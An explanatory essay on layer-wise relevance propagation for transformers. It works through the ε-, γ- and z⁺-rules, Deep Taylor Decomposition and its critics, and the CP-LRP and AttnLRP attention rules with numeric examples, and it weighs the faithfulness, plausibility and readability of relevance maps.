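# Layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers, and whether people can read its maps

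## Relevance maps and the two questions asked of them

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for explaining one output of a neural network. A network turns its input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers adjusted during training. LRP takes the score that the network gave to some answer and passes it back, layer by layer, until every word or image patch in the input has a share. This share, which may be negative, is the relevance of that word or patch, and a relevance map shows it as colour on the text or picture. Researchers devised LRP for image classifiers in 2015 and have since adapted it to transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. People ask whether the maps match what the network really depends on, and whether someone who looks at one will come away with correct beliefs about the network.

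One sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, reads "Don't waste your money." Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, took a network that sorts such sentences into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", and drew LRP maps of its decisions. The network put this sentence, correctly, in "very negative". On the map for that class "waste" is red, which means that it counted in favour, and "n't" is blue, which means that it counted against. (The network was an LSTM, a design older than the transformer that takes in words one after another, but the colours mean the same thing in both.)

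Such a map is only an arithmetical division of one score for one class, but it is hard to look at one without drawing further conclusions. The network seems to have recognised the complaint and based its verdict on "waste". The blue "n't" is odder, since to an English speaker it is what makes the sentence a warning. A reader may decide that the network misunderstood the negation, or that the review would have scored as even more negative without "n't". Finding out how deleting "n't" changes the score takes a separate experiment. A word's colour also depends on its context. In other reviews, where "worth", "funny" or "good" followed, the same negators were red on the "very negative" map.

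It is tempting to read the maps as explanations because they often look sensible. For example, the network misjudged the very positive review "It never fails to engage us." On its map for "very positive", the word "fails" is deep blue, which seems to explain the error.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on lists of numbers, called vectors. To prepare text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the token's embedding, and its values are learned in training. Images are prepared in much the same way. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and then treated the patches like words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a sequence of 1,024 patches. Their model also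 takes an extra vector at the front of the sequence, the classification token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final state is used to classify the whole image. For both text and images, the model adds information about position, since the arithmetic that follows would otherwise ignore order.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the original transformer, which was built for translation. It had six layers in the half that processes the source sentence, and each token's vector held 512 numbers. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. A skip connection adds each part's result to the vector that part received, so a token's vector is a running total, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based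 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the residual stream. Normalisation also rescales the vectors to keep training stable.

Attention takes place in several units side by side, the attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key describes what kind a position has to offer, and the value is the content that moves. The head compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and summing the products. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

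A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key. Dividing by √d stops the sums from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function replaces each number z in a row by e to the power z, then divides by the total for that row, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1. The matrix A is the head's attention map, and each row of the output O is a weighted average of the values.

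Suppose that, after division by √d, the query from "money" scores 2 against the key of "waste", 0 against "your" and 1 against "money" itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three tokens' values were single numbers, say 3, 2 and −1, the head would output about 1.9 at the position of "money", nearly all of it from "waste". A real head does this for every token at once, with longer vectors. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and one more learned matrix combined their outputs. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

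The feed-forward layer is simpler. It multiplies a token's vector by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer). It then sets the negative numbers to zero, or applies a similar but smoother function, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length. The numbers in the longer vector are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as a sentiment class, an object category, or the next token in a text. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. LRP commonly starts from the logit of a single answer rather than its probability, because the probability mixes evidence about several answers. For example, the probability of "very negative" can rise merely because the logit of "neutral" fell.

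Every part of the model adds to the running total, so Ferrando and colleagues can write a logit, ignoring normalisation, as the sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding. This sum does not yet give the contribution of each input word, because what a head adds in the tenth layer depends on everything the nine layers below it did to all the tokens.

### Attribution, and where LRP came from

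Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as splitting a single prediction into one contribution for each input feature. They treat interpretability as a property of the model itself, and explanation as a wider class that also includes examples and counterfactuals. They also distinguish attribution from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attributions can be used to answer that question only under assumptions that their users rarely state.

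A word's share of a score can differ from the effect of deleting that word. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its "negative" score when a review contains "awful" or "dreadful" or both, and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone leaves the score unchanged, so by that test neither word matters. A method that must divide the score between the words has to assign that 1, and half for each seems fair. Both answers are valid, but a reader who mistakes the shares for effects will wrongly expect the score to fall by half a point when one word is deleted.

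LRP belongs to the methods that divide. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, considered image classifiers whose output f(x) is above zero when some object is present and below zero when it is absent. They wanted a number R for every pixel such that the numbers add up, at least approximately, to the output:

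f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

A positive R is evidence that the object is present, and a negative R is evidence against it. The method is layer-wise because it imposes a stricter requirement, called conservation, that relevance must sum to the same total in every layer. For text, the method first assigns relevance to each number in a word's embedding, and Arras and colleagues add these values to get one score per word.

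Bach and colleagues acknowledged that many ways of dividing up the output satisfy conservation, and that some of them are meaningless. Their counterexample is a rule whose shares add up correctly but always have the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against a positive decision. The choice of rule therefore matters, because one network can yield quite different maps under different rules.

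Transformers made that choice harder. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so one can divide its output in proportion to what each input contributed. In attention, O = AV, and both factors depend on the input. In the small example above, "waste" contributes about 0.67 × 3. Some of the credit might belong to the value 3, and some to whatever made the weight so large, including the query from "money". *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) credits Ding and colleagues with first applying LRP to attention layers, in 2017. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance through the values only, a variant called CP-LRP. The AttnLRP method also passes relevance through the weights to the queries and keys.

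### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

A relevance map can be good in different senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated different meanings of "good". Faithfulness is how well a map matches the model's dependence on its inputs. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people would highlight. Readability is how well people can draw correct conclusions about the model from it.

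Faithfulness, plausibility and readability call for different tests. Testing faithfulness requires only the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should be kept out of this test, because anyone who could judge by eye whether a map reflects the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the map. To test plausibility, people mark the words they think justify the verdict, and their marks don't depend on which model they are later compared with. To test readability, a person studies the map and makes a claim about the model, which the experimenter then checks against the model.

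"Readability" also has a narrower sense. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides the understanding of an explanation into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and uses "readability" only for the ease of comprehension. Colours too pale to tell apart would instead be a failure of what the paper calls legibility. The broader sense covers all three steps, since a mistake at any of them can leave a viewer with a false belief.

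A faithful map can still mislead nearly everyone. A hypothetical classifier gives "ship" a logit of 2.5 for a photograph of a small boat far out at sea, cut into 1,024 patches. Its score is a plain sum over patches, so blanking a patch lowers the logit by exactly that patch's relevance, and the map contains no errors. The boat covers 8 patches with a relevance of 0.05 each, for a total of 0.4. The water covers 700 patches with 0.003 each, for a total of 2.1, or 84 per cent of the score. The sky has zero relevance. But if the strongest red stands for 0.05, each patch of water gets six per cent of full colour and looks almost white. The viewer sees a red boat on a blank background and wrongly concludes that the classifier has learned to recognise boats.

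The opposite failure, a map that is plausible but unfaithful, can occur when a model learns a shortcut from its training data. For example, a sentiment model might learn to ignore a review's prose and use only its numerical rating. If the review reads "Dull and lifeless. 4/10", a map that colours "dull" and "lifeless" red would convince readers. But replacing both words with praise would not change the model's score, while changing the 4 to a 9 would reverse its verdict. A faithful map would colour the 4, and readers would find it less plausible, which is useful because it exposes the shortcut.

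In practice, it is seldom clear in advance which situation applies. Arras and colleagues listed the ten words with the highest relevance for "very positive" across 2,210 test sentences. The list includes "wall" alongside "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". The network may have learned a strange association, or the method may have assigned relevance to the wrong word. The list alone cannot show which happened. It also cannot show whether the method was right about "charm", though readers seldom question a word they expect to see.

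Better performance by users does not prove that a map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as courts, where a judge might mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for a true one. They also think it is a mistake to expect perfect faithfulness from any method, and call for measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

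### The assumption that a map explains itself

Writers on heat maps often go straight from "the map shows what mattered" to "people can see what mattered". Bach and colleagues already expected a human expert to verify a classifier's decision "intuitively" from the coloured pixels. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, count LRP among the heat-map methods and hold that such displays help people understand how a model behaves. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of a related family of image maps, write that a heat map gives a "compact and human-readable view of where the model looked". They grant that it is not a complete explanation and that a sharp map can be unfaithful, but they call it "human-readable" as though that followed from the format.

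There is reason to doubt both halves of the assumption. On the model's side, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who sees only one of those maps cannot tell that another method would have coloured the input differently. On the viewer's side, Schuff (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that a word's length affects how important lay readers think it is. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the colours of neighbouring words do too.

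## How relevance is passed back through ordinary layers

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. These include the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the two matrices in each feed-forward layer, and the matrix that produces the logits. LRP uses the same basic rule for all of them.

### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer computes its output number j as

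zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

where xᵢ is input number i, wᵢⱼ is the learned weight that connects input i to output j, and the bias bⱼ is a learned constant that the layer adds whatever the input. The product xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to output j.

LRP starts at the logit and works backwards, so by the time it reaches this layer every output j already has a relevance Rⱼ. Conservation then requires

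Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = f(x)

where Rᵢ is the relevance of input i and f(x) is the score under explanation. Bach and colleagues enforce this neuron by neuron. LRP splits the relevance of each output into pieces, one for every input that fed it, and the pieces must add up to Rⱼ. The relevance of an input is the sum of the pieces it gets from all the outputs it fed.

The ε-rule makes each piece proportional to the input's contribution:

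Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

Here sign(zⱼ) is −1 if zⱼ is negative and 1 otherwise, and the stabiliser ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Both ε and the bias can be zero in a first example.

A neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1 receives contributions of 6 and −1, so its output is 5. If the neuron's relevance is also 5, the inputs get relevance 6/5 × 5 = 6 and −1/5 × 5 = −1. The input that lowered the output has negative relevance, and the two shares add up to 5.

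If a neuron's two contributions are 101 and −100, they nearly cancel, and its output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, its inputs receive relevance of 101 and −100. These shares add up to 1, as conservation requires, but each is about a hundred times the size of the relevance being divided.

Whether the score of 101 exaggerates the input's effect depends on the next step. Removing that input would lower the cancelling neuron's output by 101, from 1 to −100. But if the next step is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the value passed on drops only from 1 to 0, and the score badly overstates the effect.

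A larger ε dampens such scores. With ε = 1, the cancelling neuron's denominator doubles from 1 to 2, and the shares shrink to 50.5 and −50. They now add up to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half the relevance. The neuron with output 5 loses only a sixth of its relevance. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε would absorb everything. In language models ε is usually tiny, and Achtibat and colleagues treat the loss as negligible.

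Biases absorb relevance too. If the neuron with contributions 6 and −1 also has a bias of 5, its output is 10. If its relevance is also 10, the inputs still get 6 and −1, and the bias gets the other 5, which does not appear on the map because the bias is not part of any word or patch. (With a negative bias, the inputs together get more relevance than the neuron had.) One can spread the bias's share over the inputs or count the bias as an extra neuron. Counting it as a neuron formally preserves conservation, but the word scores no longer add up to the logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest testing an implementation by setting every bias to zero and checking whether the scores then add up to the logit.

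### Activation functions and the γ-rule

An activation function, such as the ReLU in a feed-forward layer, turns one number into one number. All the relevance goes to that single input, so the identity rule passes it back unchanged: Rᵢ = Rⱼ. The function still affects the map because it determines how much the neuron contributes to the next layer. A neuron that a ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing and gets no relevance. According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP programs for transformers skipped the feed-forward layers altogether, and Eberle and colleagues produced the first complete implementation in 2023.

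For networks in which near-cancellation makes the maps noisy, there is the γ-rule, which boosts positive weights before dividing:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

The symbol w⁺ means the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and γ is a positive number chosen by the user. If the inputs are positive, as they often are after a ReLU, then with γ = 0.25 the contribution of 101 counts as 126.25 and the −100 stays unchanged. The denominator rises from 1 to 26.25, and the shares fall from 101 and −100 to about 4.8 and −3.8. For the neuron with contributions 6 and −1, the shares hardly change, becoming about 5.8 and −0.8.

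The drawback is that the γ-rule gives less weight to evidence against the answer. As γ grows without limit, it becomes the z⁺-rule, which assigns no relevance to negative contributions.

In practice, people mix the rules. In his tutorial *Implementing Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2016, later revised), Montavon explains the image classifier VGG-16 with γ = 0.25 in the lower layers, a sizeable ε in the middle layers and plain proportional division at the top. On the map for "castle", the outline of the castle is red and a traffic sign is blue. For transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule only in image models, because they saw pronounced noise there and none in language models.

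### Deriving the rules from a Taylor expansion

The rules so far are sensible conventions. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) wanted a firmer basis for choosing among the many ways of dividing relevance that satisfy conservation.

They started from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function f near a reference point x̃ by a straight line:

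f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ sᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

where sᵢ is the slope of f with respect to input i, measured at the reference point. If f(x̃) = 0, the whole score is in the sum, and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a classifier that detects buildings, a good reference point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference between the two images then contains only the building, and so does the map.

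Finding such a point for a whole network is hard. Deep Taylor Decomposition instead expands one neuron at a time, and what it expands is the neuron's relevance. It assumes that this relevance equals the neuron's output times a constant. For a neuron with a ReLU and a positive output, the slopes are then simply the weights times that constant. To find a reference point, start at the actual input x and move in some direction v until the output reaches zero. Put into the expansion, this point gives

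Rᵢ = [wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ] · R

where R is the neuron's relevance. The constant has cancelled out, and the direction v is left as a free choice. Each choice produces a different rule, as the neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and relevance 5 shows:

| Reference point | Resulting rule | Relevance of the input 2 | Relevance of the input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ε-rule with ε = 0 | 6 | −1 |
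| (0.18, 0.55) | γ-rule with γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 |
| (0.33, 1) | z⁺-rule | 5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | w²-rule (nearest point with zero output) | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 5, but the input of 1 counts against the output in two of them, is irrelevant in another and counts in favour in the last. The sign changes because relevance measures a difference from the reference point. The input's weight is negative, so an input of 1 lowers the output compared with an input of 0 but raises it compared with an input of 1.5.

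### The objection that any rule can be justified

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this freedom invalidates the derivation. A ReLU network has constant slopes within a small region around an input, and the slopes change outside that region. A first-order expansion is therefore exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region, and the LRP rules do not require reference points to stay inside it. In a small network with random weights, every rule they tried put some reference points outside the region.

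When the reference points are valid, the result depends on whether they move with the input. If they stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the result is the slope of the whole network times the input's distance from the reference point. With a reference point of zero, this is Gradient × Input, the simple method that Deep Taylor Decomposition was meant to improve on. If the reference points move with the input, the formula for the next layer down also depends on how they move. The theory doesn't limit that movement, so a suitable choice of movement can produce any map.

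The experiment with random weights is a counterexample to a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how inaccurate a trained transformer's maps are. The argument about freedom seems to me harder to answer, and the field's advice on choosing rules supports it. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview in which Montavon and colleagues tell users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This advice is a reason to expect readable maps but not faithful ones.

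Sixt, Granz and Landgraf reported in 2020 that randomising a network's last layer does not change the maps produced by the z⁺-rule. The rule uses only positive numbers, and a long product of positive matrices settles into one fixed pattern, whatever the later layers compute. Arras, Osman and Samek replied in 2022 with a test in which a network answers questions about pictures of simple solids, such as what shape an object has. They found that the z⁺-rule highlighted the right objects, and suggested that the failure might be limited to extremely deep networks.

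Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt that test with a network of similar accuracy (93.47 per cent) and compared 1,000 maps. The map changed when they asked a different question, but looked the same when they kept the question and asked for the evidence for a wrong answer. Information about the question enters the network early enough to steer the map to the right object, which makes the map plausible, but the map is unfaithful in that it does not reflect what the final layers do with that information. Retraining those layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the explanation.

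This failure does not directly apply to language models, where the ε-rule keeps the negative weights. Achtibat and colleagues also leave fewer choices open in the derivation. They multiply the slopes by the inputs, rather than by the distance from the reference point, and assign whatever is left over to a bias term. A linear layer has the same slopes everywhere, so every reference point then leads to the ε-rule. With the γ-rule in image models, the user must still choose γ, so the rule has to be justified by testing the maps it produces.

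### LRP as Gradient × Input with altered derivatives

The link to Gradient × Input that Sixt and Landgraf hold against the theory is useful for computing. Write gⱼ for the derivative of the score with respect to zⱼ, and suppose that Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. Multiplying by the input gives

xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

which is the ε-rule with ε = 0. In linear layers, then, LRP needs nothing beyond the ordinary derivatives that every deep-learning library computes.

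LRP and Gradient × Input give different results at activation functions other than ReLU. Many transformers use a smoother function called GELU, which turns an input of 1 into about 0.84. Its slope there is about 1.08, so Gradient × Input would pass back 29 per cent more relevance than arrived. The identity rule uses output divided by input, here 0.84, in place of the slope, so the relevance stays the same. At an input of −1, the slope and this ratio have opposite signs.

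A programmer can make the change without changing the model's outputs by rewriting the function as its input times the ratio of output to input, and having the software treat the ratio as a constant. The backward pass then uses the altered derivative. Arras and colleagues prove that the same approach works for the z⁺-rule and for the rules that LRP uses in attention and normalisation. The approach also removes the division by zⱼ, so ε is no longer needed.

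These small changes greatly affect the results. Arras and colleagues asked which earlier words led a language model to choose a singular or plural verb. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, AttnLRP placed the verb's subject among the two highest-scoring tokens in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for plain Gradient × Input and 24 per cent for random scores.

### Cost and software

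LRP produces a complete map with one forward pass and one backward pass. Leave-one-out scores require a separate run for every input removed, so an image of 1,024 patches takes 1,025 runs, including one with nothing removed. LRP also gives the relevance of every neuron in the intermediate layers, whereas a removal method would need a new set of runs for each layer. But removal measures the effect of a deletion directly, and it needs less memory because a backward pass depends on stored intermediate results. It is also practical for short inputs, such as a twenty-word review, which takes 21 runs.

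Running time depends on the software as well as the number of passes. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, originally computed the relevance explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues used altered derivatives instead, which made AttnLRP nearly twice as fast on the language model BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT's documentation now describes its explicit version as slow. It also states that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

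LXT has to be adapted to each family of models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which automates this. It attaches rules to elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the record of operations that a deep-learning library keeps for computing derivatives. This record lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs. For a sum c = a + b, both derivatives are 1 regardless of a and b, so the library does not store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP postpones the division, searches further down the record for stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the division.

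DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered all but 25 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for text, images and sound. It needed no model-specific code. On an image transformer, it ran at 9.7 iterations per second, compared with 6.0 for the existing AttnLRP software and 59.9 for Gradient × Input.

DynamicLRP does not automate the choice of rules. For the image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set γ by hand, to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear ones. For additions, they propose dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size. If the sum 6 + (−1) = 5 has a relevance of 5, the terms receive about 4.3 and 0.7, so the −1 gets positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues divided the score the same way in their counterexample.

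## How relevance is passed back through an attention head

The rules for linear layers rely on fixed weights, but an attention head computes O = AV, where both the weights A and the values V depend on the input. A rule for the head must therefore divide relevance between the values, which carry the content, and the queries and keys, which determine where the content comes from.

A very small head is enough to compare the rules. It attends to two tokens, and its query, keys and values are single numbers. The query is 1, the keys are ln 3 (about 1.099) and 0, and the values are 2 and 4. Multiplying the query by each key gives the attention scores z₁ = 1.099 and z₂ = 0. Softmax turns them into the weights A₁ = 0.75 and A₂ = 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. For simplicity, this output is also the score being explained, so the head has a relevance of 2.5 to pass back.

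### Why Gradient × Input does not conserve relevance

In a linear layer without a bias, Gradient × Input scores (each input times its slope) add up to the output. In the small head, the values get 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, which already add up to the output of 2.5. But the query and keys get scores too. Increasing the first key slightly moves weight from the second token, whose value is 4, to the first, whose value is 2, so the output falls. The slope is A₁(v₁ − O) = 0.75 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.375, and multiplying it by the key gives −0.412. The query also gets −0.412, and the second key gets nothing because it is zero. The total is therefore 1.676, so a third of the relevance is lost.

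Ali and colleagues derived the size of this gap. For a single output, their Proposition 3.1 comes to

total relevance of the inputs = R(O) + 2 · Cov(z, v) · ∂f/∂O

where ∂f/∂O is the slope of the final score with respect to the head's output (here 1) and Cov(z, v) is the covariance between attention scores and values. One computes it by treating the attention weights as probabilities and subtracting the product of the two averages from the average product. In the small head, the average product is 0.75 × 1.099 × 2 = 1.648 and the product of the averages is 0.824 × 2.5 = 2.060. The covariance is therefore −0.412, and twice that is exactly the missing relevance. One covariance comes from the keys and the other from the query. The proposition assumes that the scores and the inputs average to zero, but the derivation in the paper's appendix produces the same two covariances without that assumption.

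The total relevance that Gradient × Input hands out can be larger or smaller than the output. If the two values are swapped, the token with the higher score also has the higher value, so the covariance becomes positive. The output is then 3.5, but Gradient × Input hands out about 4.32. The covariance is zero if all the scores or all the values are equal, but Ali and colleagues think zero covariance is unlikely in practice, because a head computes scores and values from the same embeddings. They worry that some heads will get too large a part in the explanation and others too small a part.

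The failure occurs because a head's output need not grow in proportion to its input. The sum of all Gradient × Input scores is the rate at which the output grows when every input grows by the same percentage. In a linear layer, one per cent more input gives one per cent more output. In a head, larger value vectors have the same effect, but larger queries and keys make the attention more concentrated, which can raise or lower the output.

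Ali and colleagues compared the relevance totals with the actual outputs in two trained transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. On the digits, the Gradient × Input totals came close to falling as the output rose. Attention was only part of the cause, since the normalisation layers lose relevance too. With new rules for both, the totals followed the outputs closely, and Ali and colleagues attributed the small remaining gaps to biases.

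### CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants

Because CP-LRP, their remedy, holds the attention weights constant, the head becomes a linear layer whose weights happen to be A, and the ordinary rule applies:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ [Aⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₖ Aⱼₖvₖ] · R(Oⱼ)

where j runs over the positions that attended to token i. In the small head, the first token gets 1.5 and the second gets 1.0. The query and the keys get zero, and nothing is lost.

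As with activation functions, a programmer can implement this rule by running Gradient × Input with the attention weights treated as constants, which also reduces computation. On short film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.014 seconds per explanation with the attention rule and 0.017 with plain Gradient × Input.

Arras and colleagues trace the rule to earlier work on LSTMs. These networks multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the signal passes. The LRP rule for that product gives all the relevance to the signal. CP-LRP treats an attention weight as a gate and a value as a signal.

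The analogy doesn't prove that a gate deserves no credit. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which describes an attribution method based on game theory, also holds the attention weights fixed. It presents this as an assumption that the explanation should show which values the output came through, given the weights the head actually used. The query's relevance is zero because of this assumption, so the zero is not evidence that the query was unimportant.

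### AttnLRP divides relevance between the weights and the values

AttnLRP passes relevance back through the whole calculation in three steps, starting with the product of the attention weights and the values. When two numbers that both depend on the input are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split in two ways. One is a Taylor expansion in which the factors share the leftover term equally. The other uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. If an absent factor counts as zero, the product stays zero until the last factor is added. Each factor is last in the same number of orders, so each receives an equal share.

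A head adds up many such products. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among them in proportion to their size, then halves each share:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ)

where p runs over the numbers in a value vector. The formula for R(Vᵢₚ) is the same except that the sum runs over j. (Both leave out the tiny stabiliser ε.) Without the 2, the rule would treat the values as fixed when scoring the weights and the weights as fixed when scoring the values, and would hand out all the relevance twice. Achtibat and colleagues prove this and find the fault in some earlier versions of LRP for transformers.

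In the small head, the two products are 1.5 and 1.0. The values therefore get 0.75 and 0.5, and so do the weights.

The next step takes the relevance of the weights back through the softmax to the attention scores:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · [R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ)]

This formula comes from a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax at the actual scores. Arras and colleagues prove it is the same as applying Gradient × Input to the softmax alone. The weights of the small head have a total relevance of 1.25, so the first score receives 1.099 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25) = −0.206. The second score is zero, so it receives no relevance.

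The minus sign means that more attention to the first token would lower the output, because that token's value of 2 is below the head's current average of 2.5. The first score accounts for about 0.206 of the weight A₁ and reduces A₂ by the same amount. Each unit of A₁ has a relevance of 1 (0.75 / 0.75), and each unit of A₂ has a relevance of 2, because the second token's value is twice as large. The gain on the first token is therefore 0.206 and the loss on the second is 0.412, which gives a net relevance of −0.206.

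The softmax received a relevance of 1.25 and passed −0.206 back to the score. The remaining 1.456 went to a bias term. This is more than the softmax received because the score's share was negative.

The last step divides the relevance of each attention score between the query and the key, again by halves. Both the query and the first key get −0.103. (In a real head, the score is a sum of products, and each product first gets its proportional share.) The full results for the small head are:

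| | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First key | −0.412 | 0 | −0.103 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | −0.412 | 0 | −0.103 |
| Total passed back | 1.676 | 2.5 | 1.044 |
| Softmax bias | none | none | 1.456 |

A map adds together the relevance of each token's parts. If the query comes from the second token, which attends to the first token and to itself, AttnLRP gives the first token 0.647 and the second 0.397. CP-LRP gives them 1.5 and 1.0. The ratio between the two tokens is similar in both maps, although the AttnLRP scores add up to only 42 per cent of the output.

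The table also shows how AttnLRP relates to Gradient × Input. The values get half of their Gradient × Input scores, and the query and key get a quarter, because AttnLRP halves relevance at every product in the backward pass. In deep models the halvings compound, so a contribution that travelled through the values of three successive heads gets an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would assign to it, while one that bypassed those heads through skip connections keeps all its relevance. AttnLRP and CP-LRP can therefore produce different maps even where the queries and keys hardly matter.

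### Whether the softmax needs a bias term

Ali and colleagues want every component to conserve relevance, so they would count the 1.456 as a failure. Achtibat and colleagues accept strict conservation for products and normalisation, which output zero when their input is zero, but not for the softmax. If all the attention scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N. That part of the weight doesn't come from the scores, so they think its relevance should go to a bias term, as it does in a linear layer. Relevance is then formally conserved if the bias is counted as an extra neuron.

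They also argue on practical grounds that rules that force all the relevance through the softmax tend to be numerically unstable. One such rule passes the relevance of each weight straight to its own score. In the small head, this would give the second score 0.5 although that score is zero. In a head with longer vectors, a score of zero may be the sum of two products, 1 and −1. Splitting the 0.5 between them in proportion to their values means dividing by their sum, which is zero. Adding a stabiliser of one millionth to the sum gives shares of about 500,000 and −500,000. Spreading the bias's relevance evenly over the scores causes the same problem.

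Another option is to leave out the bias and scale up the rest until the total is right. The first score in the small head would then get the whole 1.25. That relevance has the wrong sign, so the map would show attention to the first token as having raised the output.

Achtibat and colleagues tried the first two rules on LLaMA 2-7b, a language model Meta released in 2023. Relevance reached a magnitude of about 10¹⁵, and the maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, relevance stayed between −4 and 4. This is good evidence against strict conservation inside the softmax, but not against CP-LRP, which conserves relevance by passing none through the softmax.

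In practice, the bias can absorb a lot of the relevance. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) adapted LRP to a range of vision transformers and compared the two attention rules. AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP retained 0.82. They conclude that AttnLRP sharpens a map's contrast but does not decompose the logit. They chose CP-LRP as their default, even though AttnLRP was better at locating the object in a standard vision transformer.

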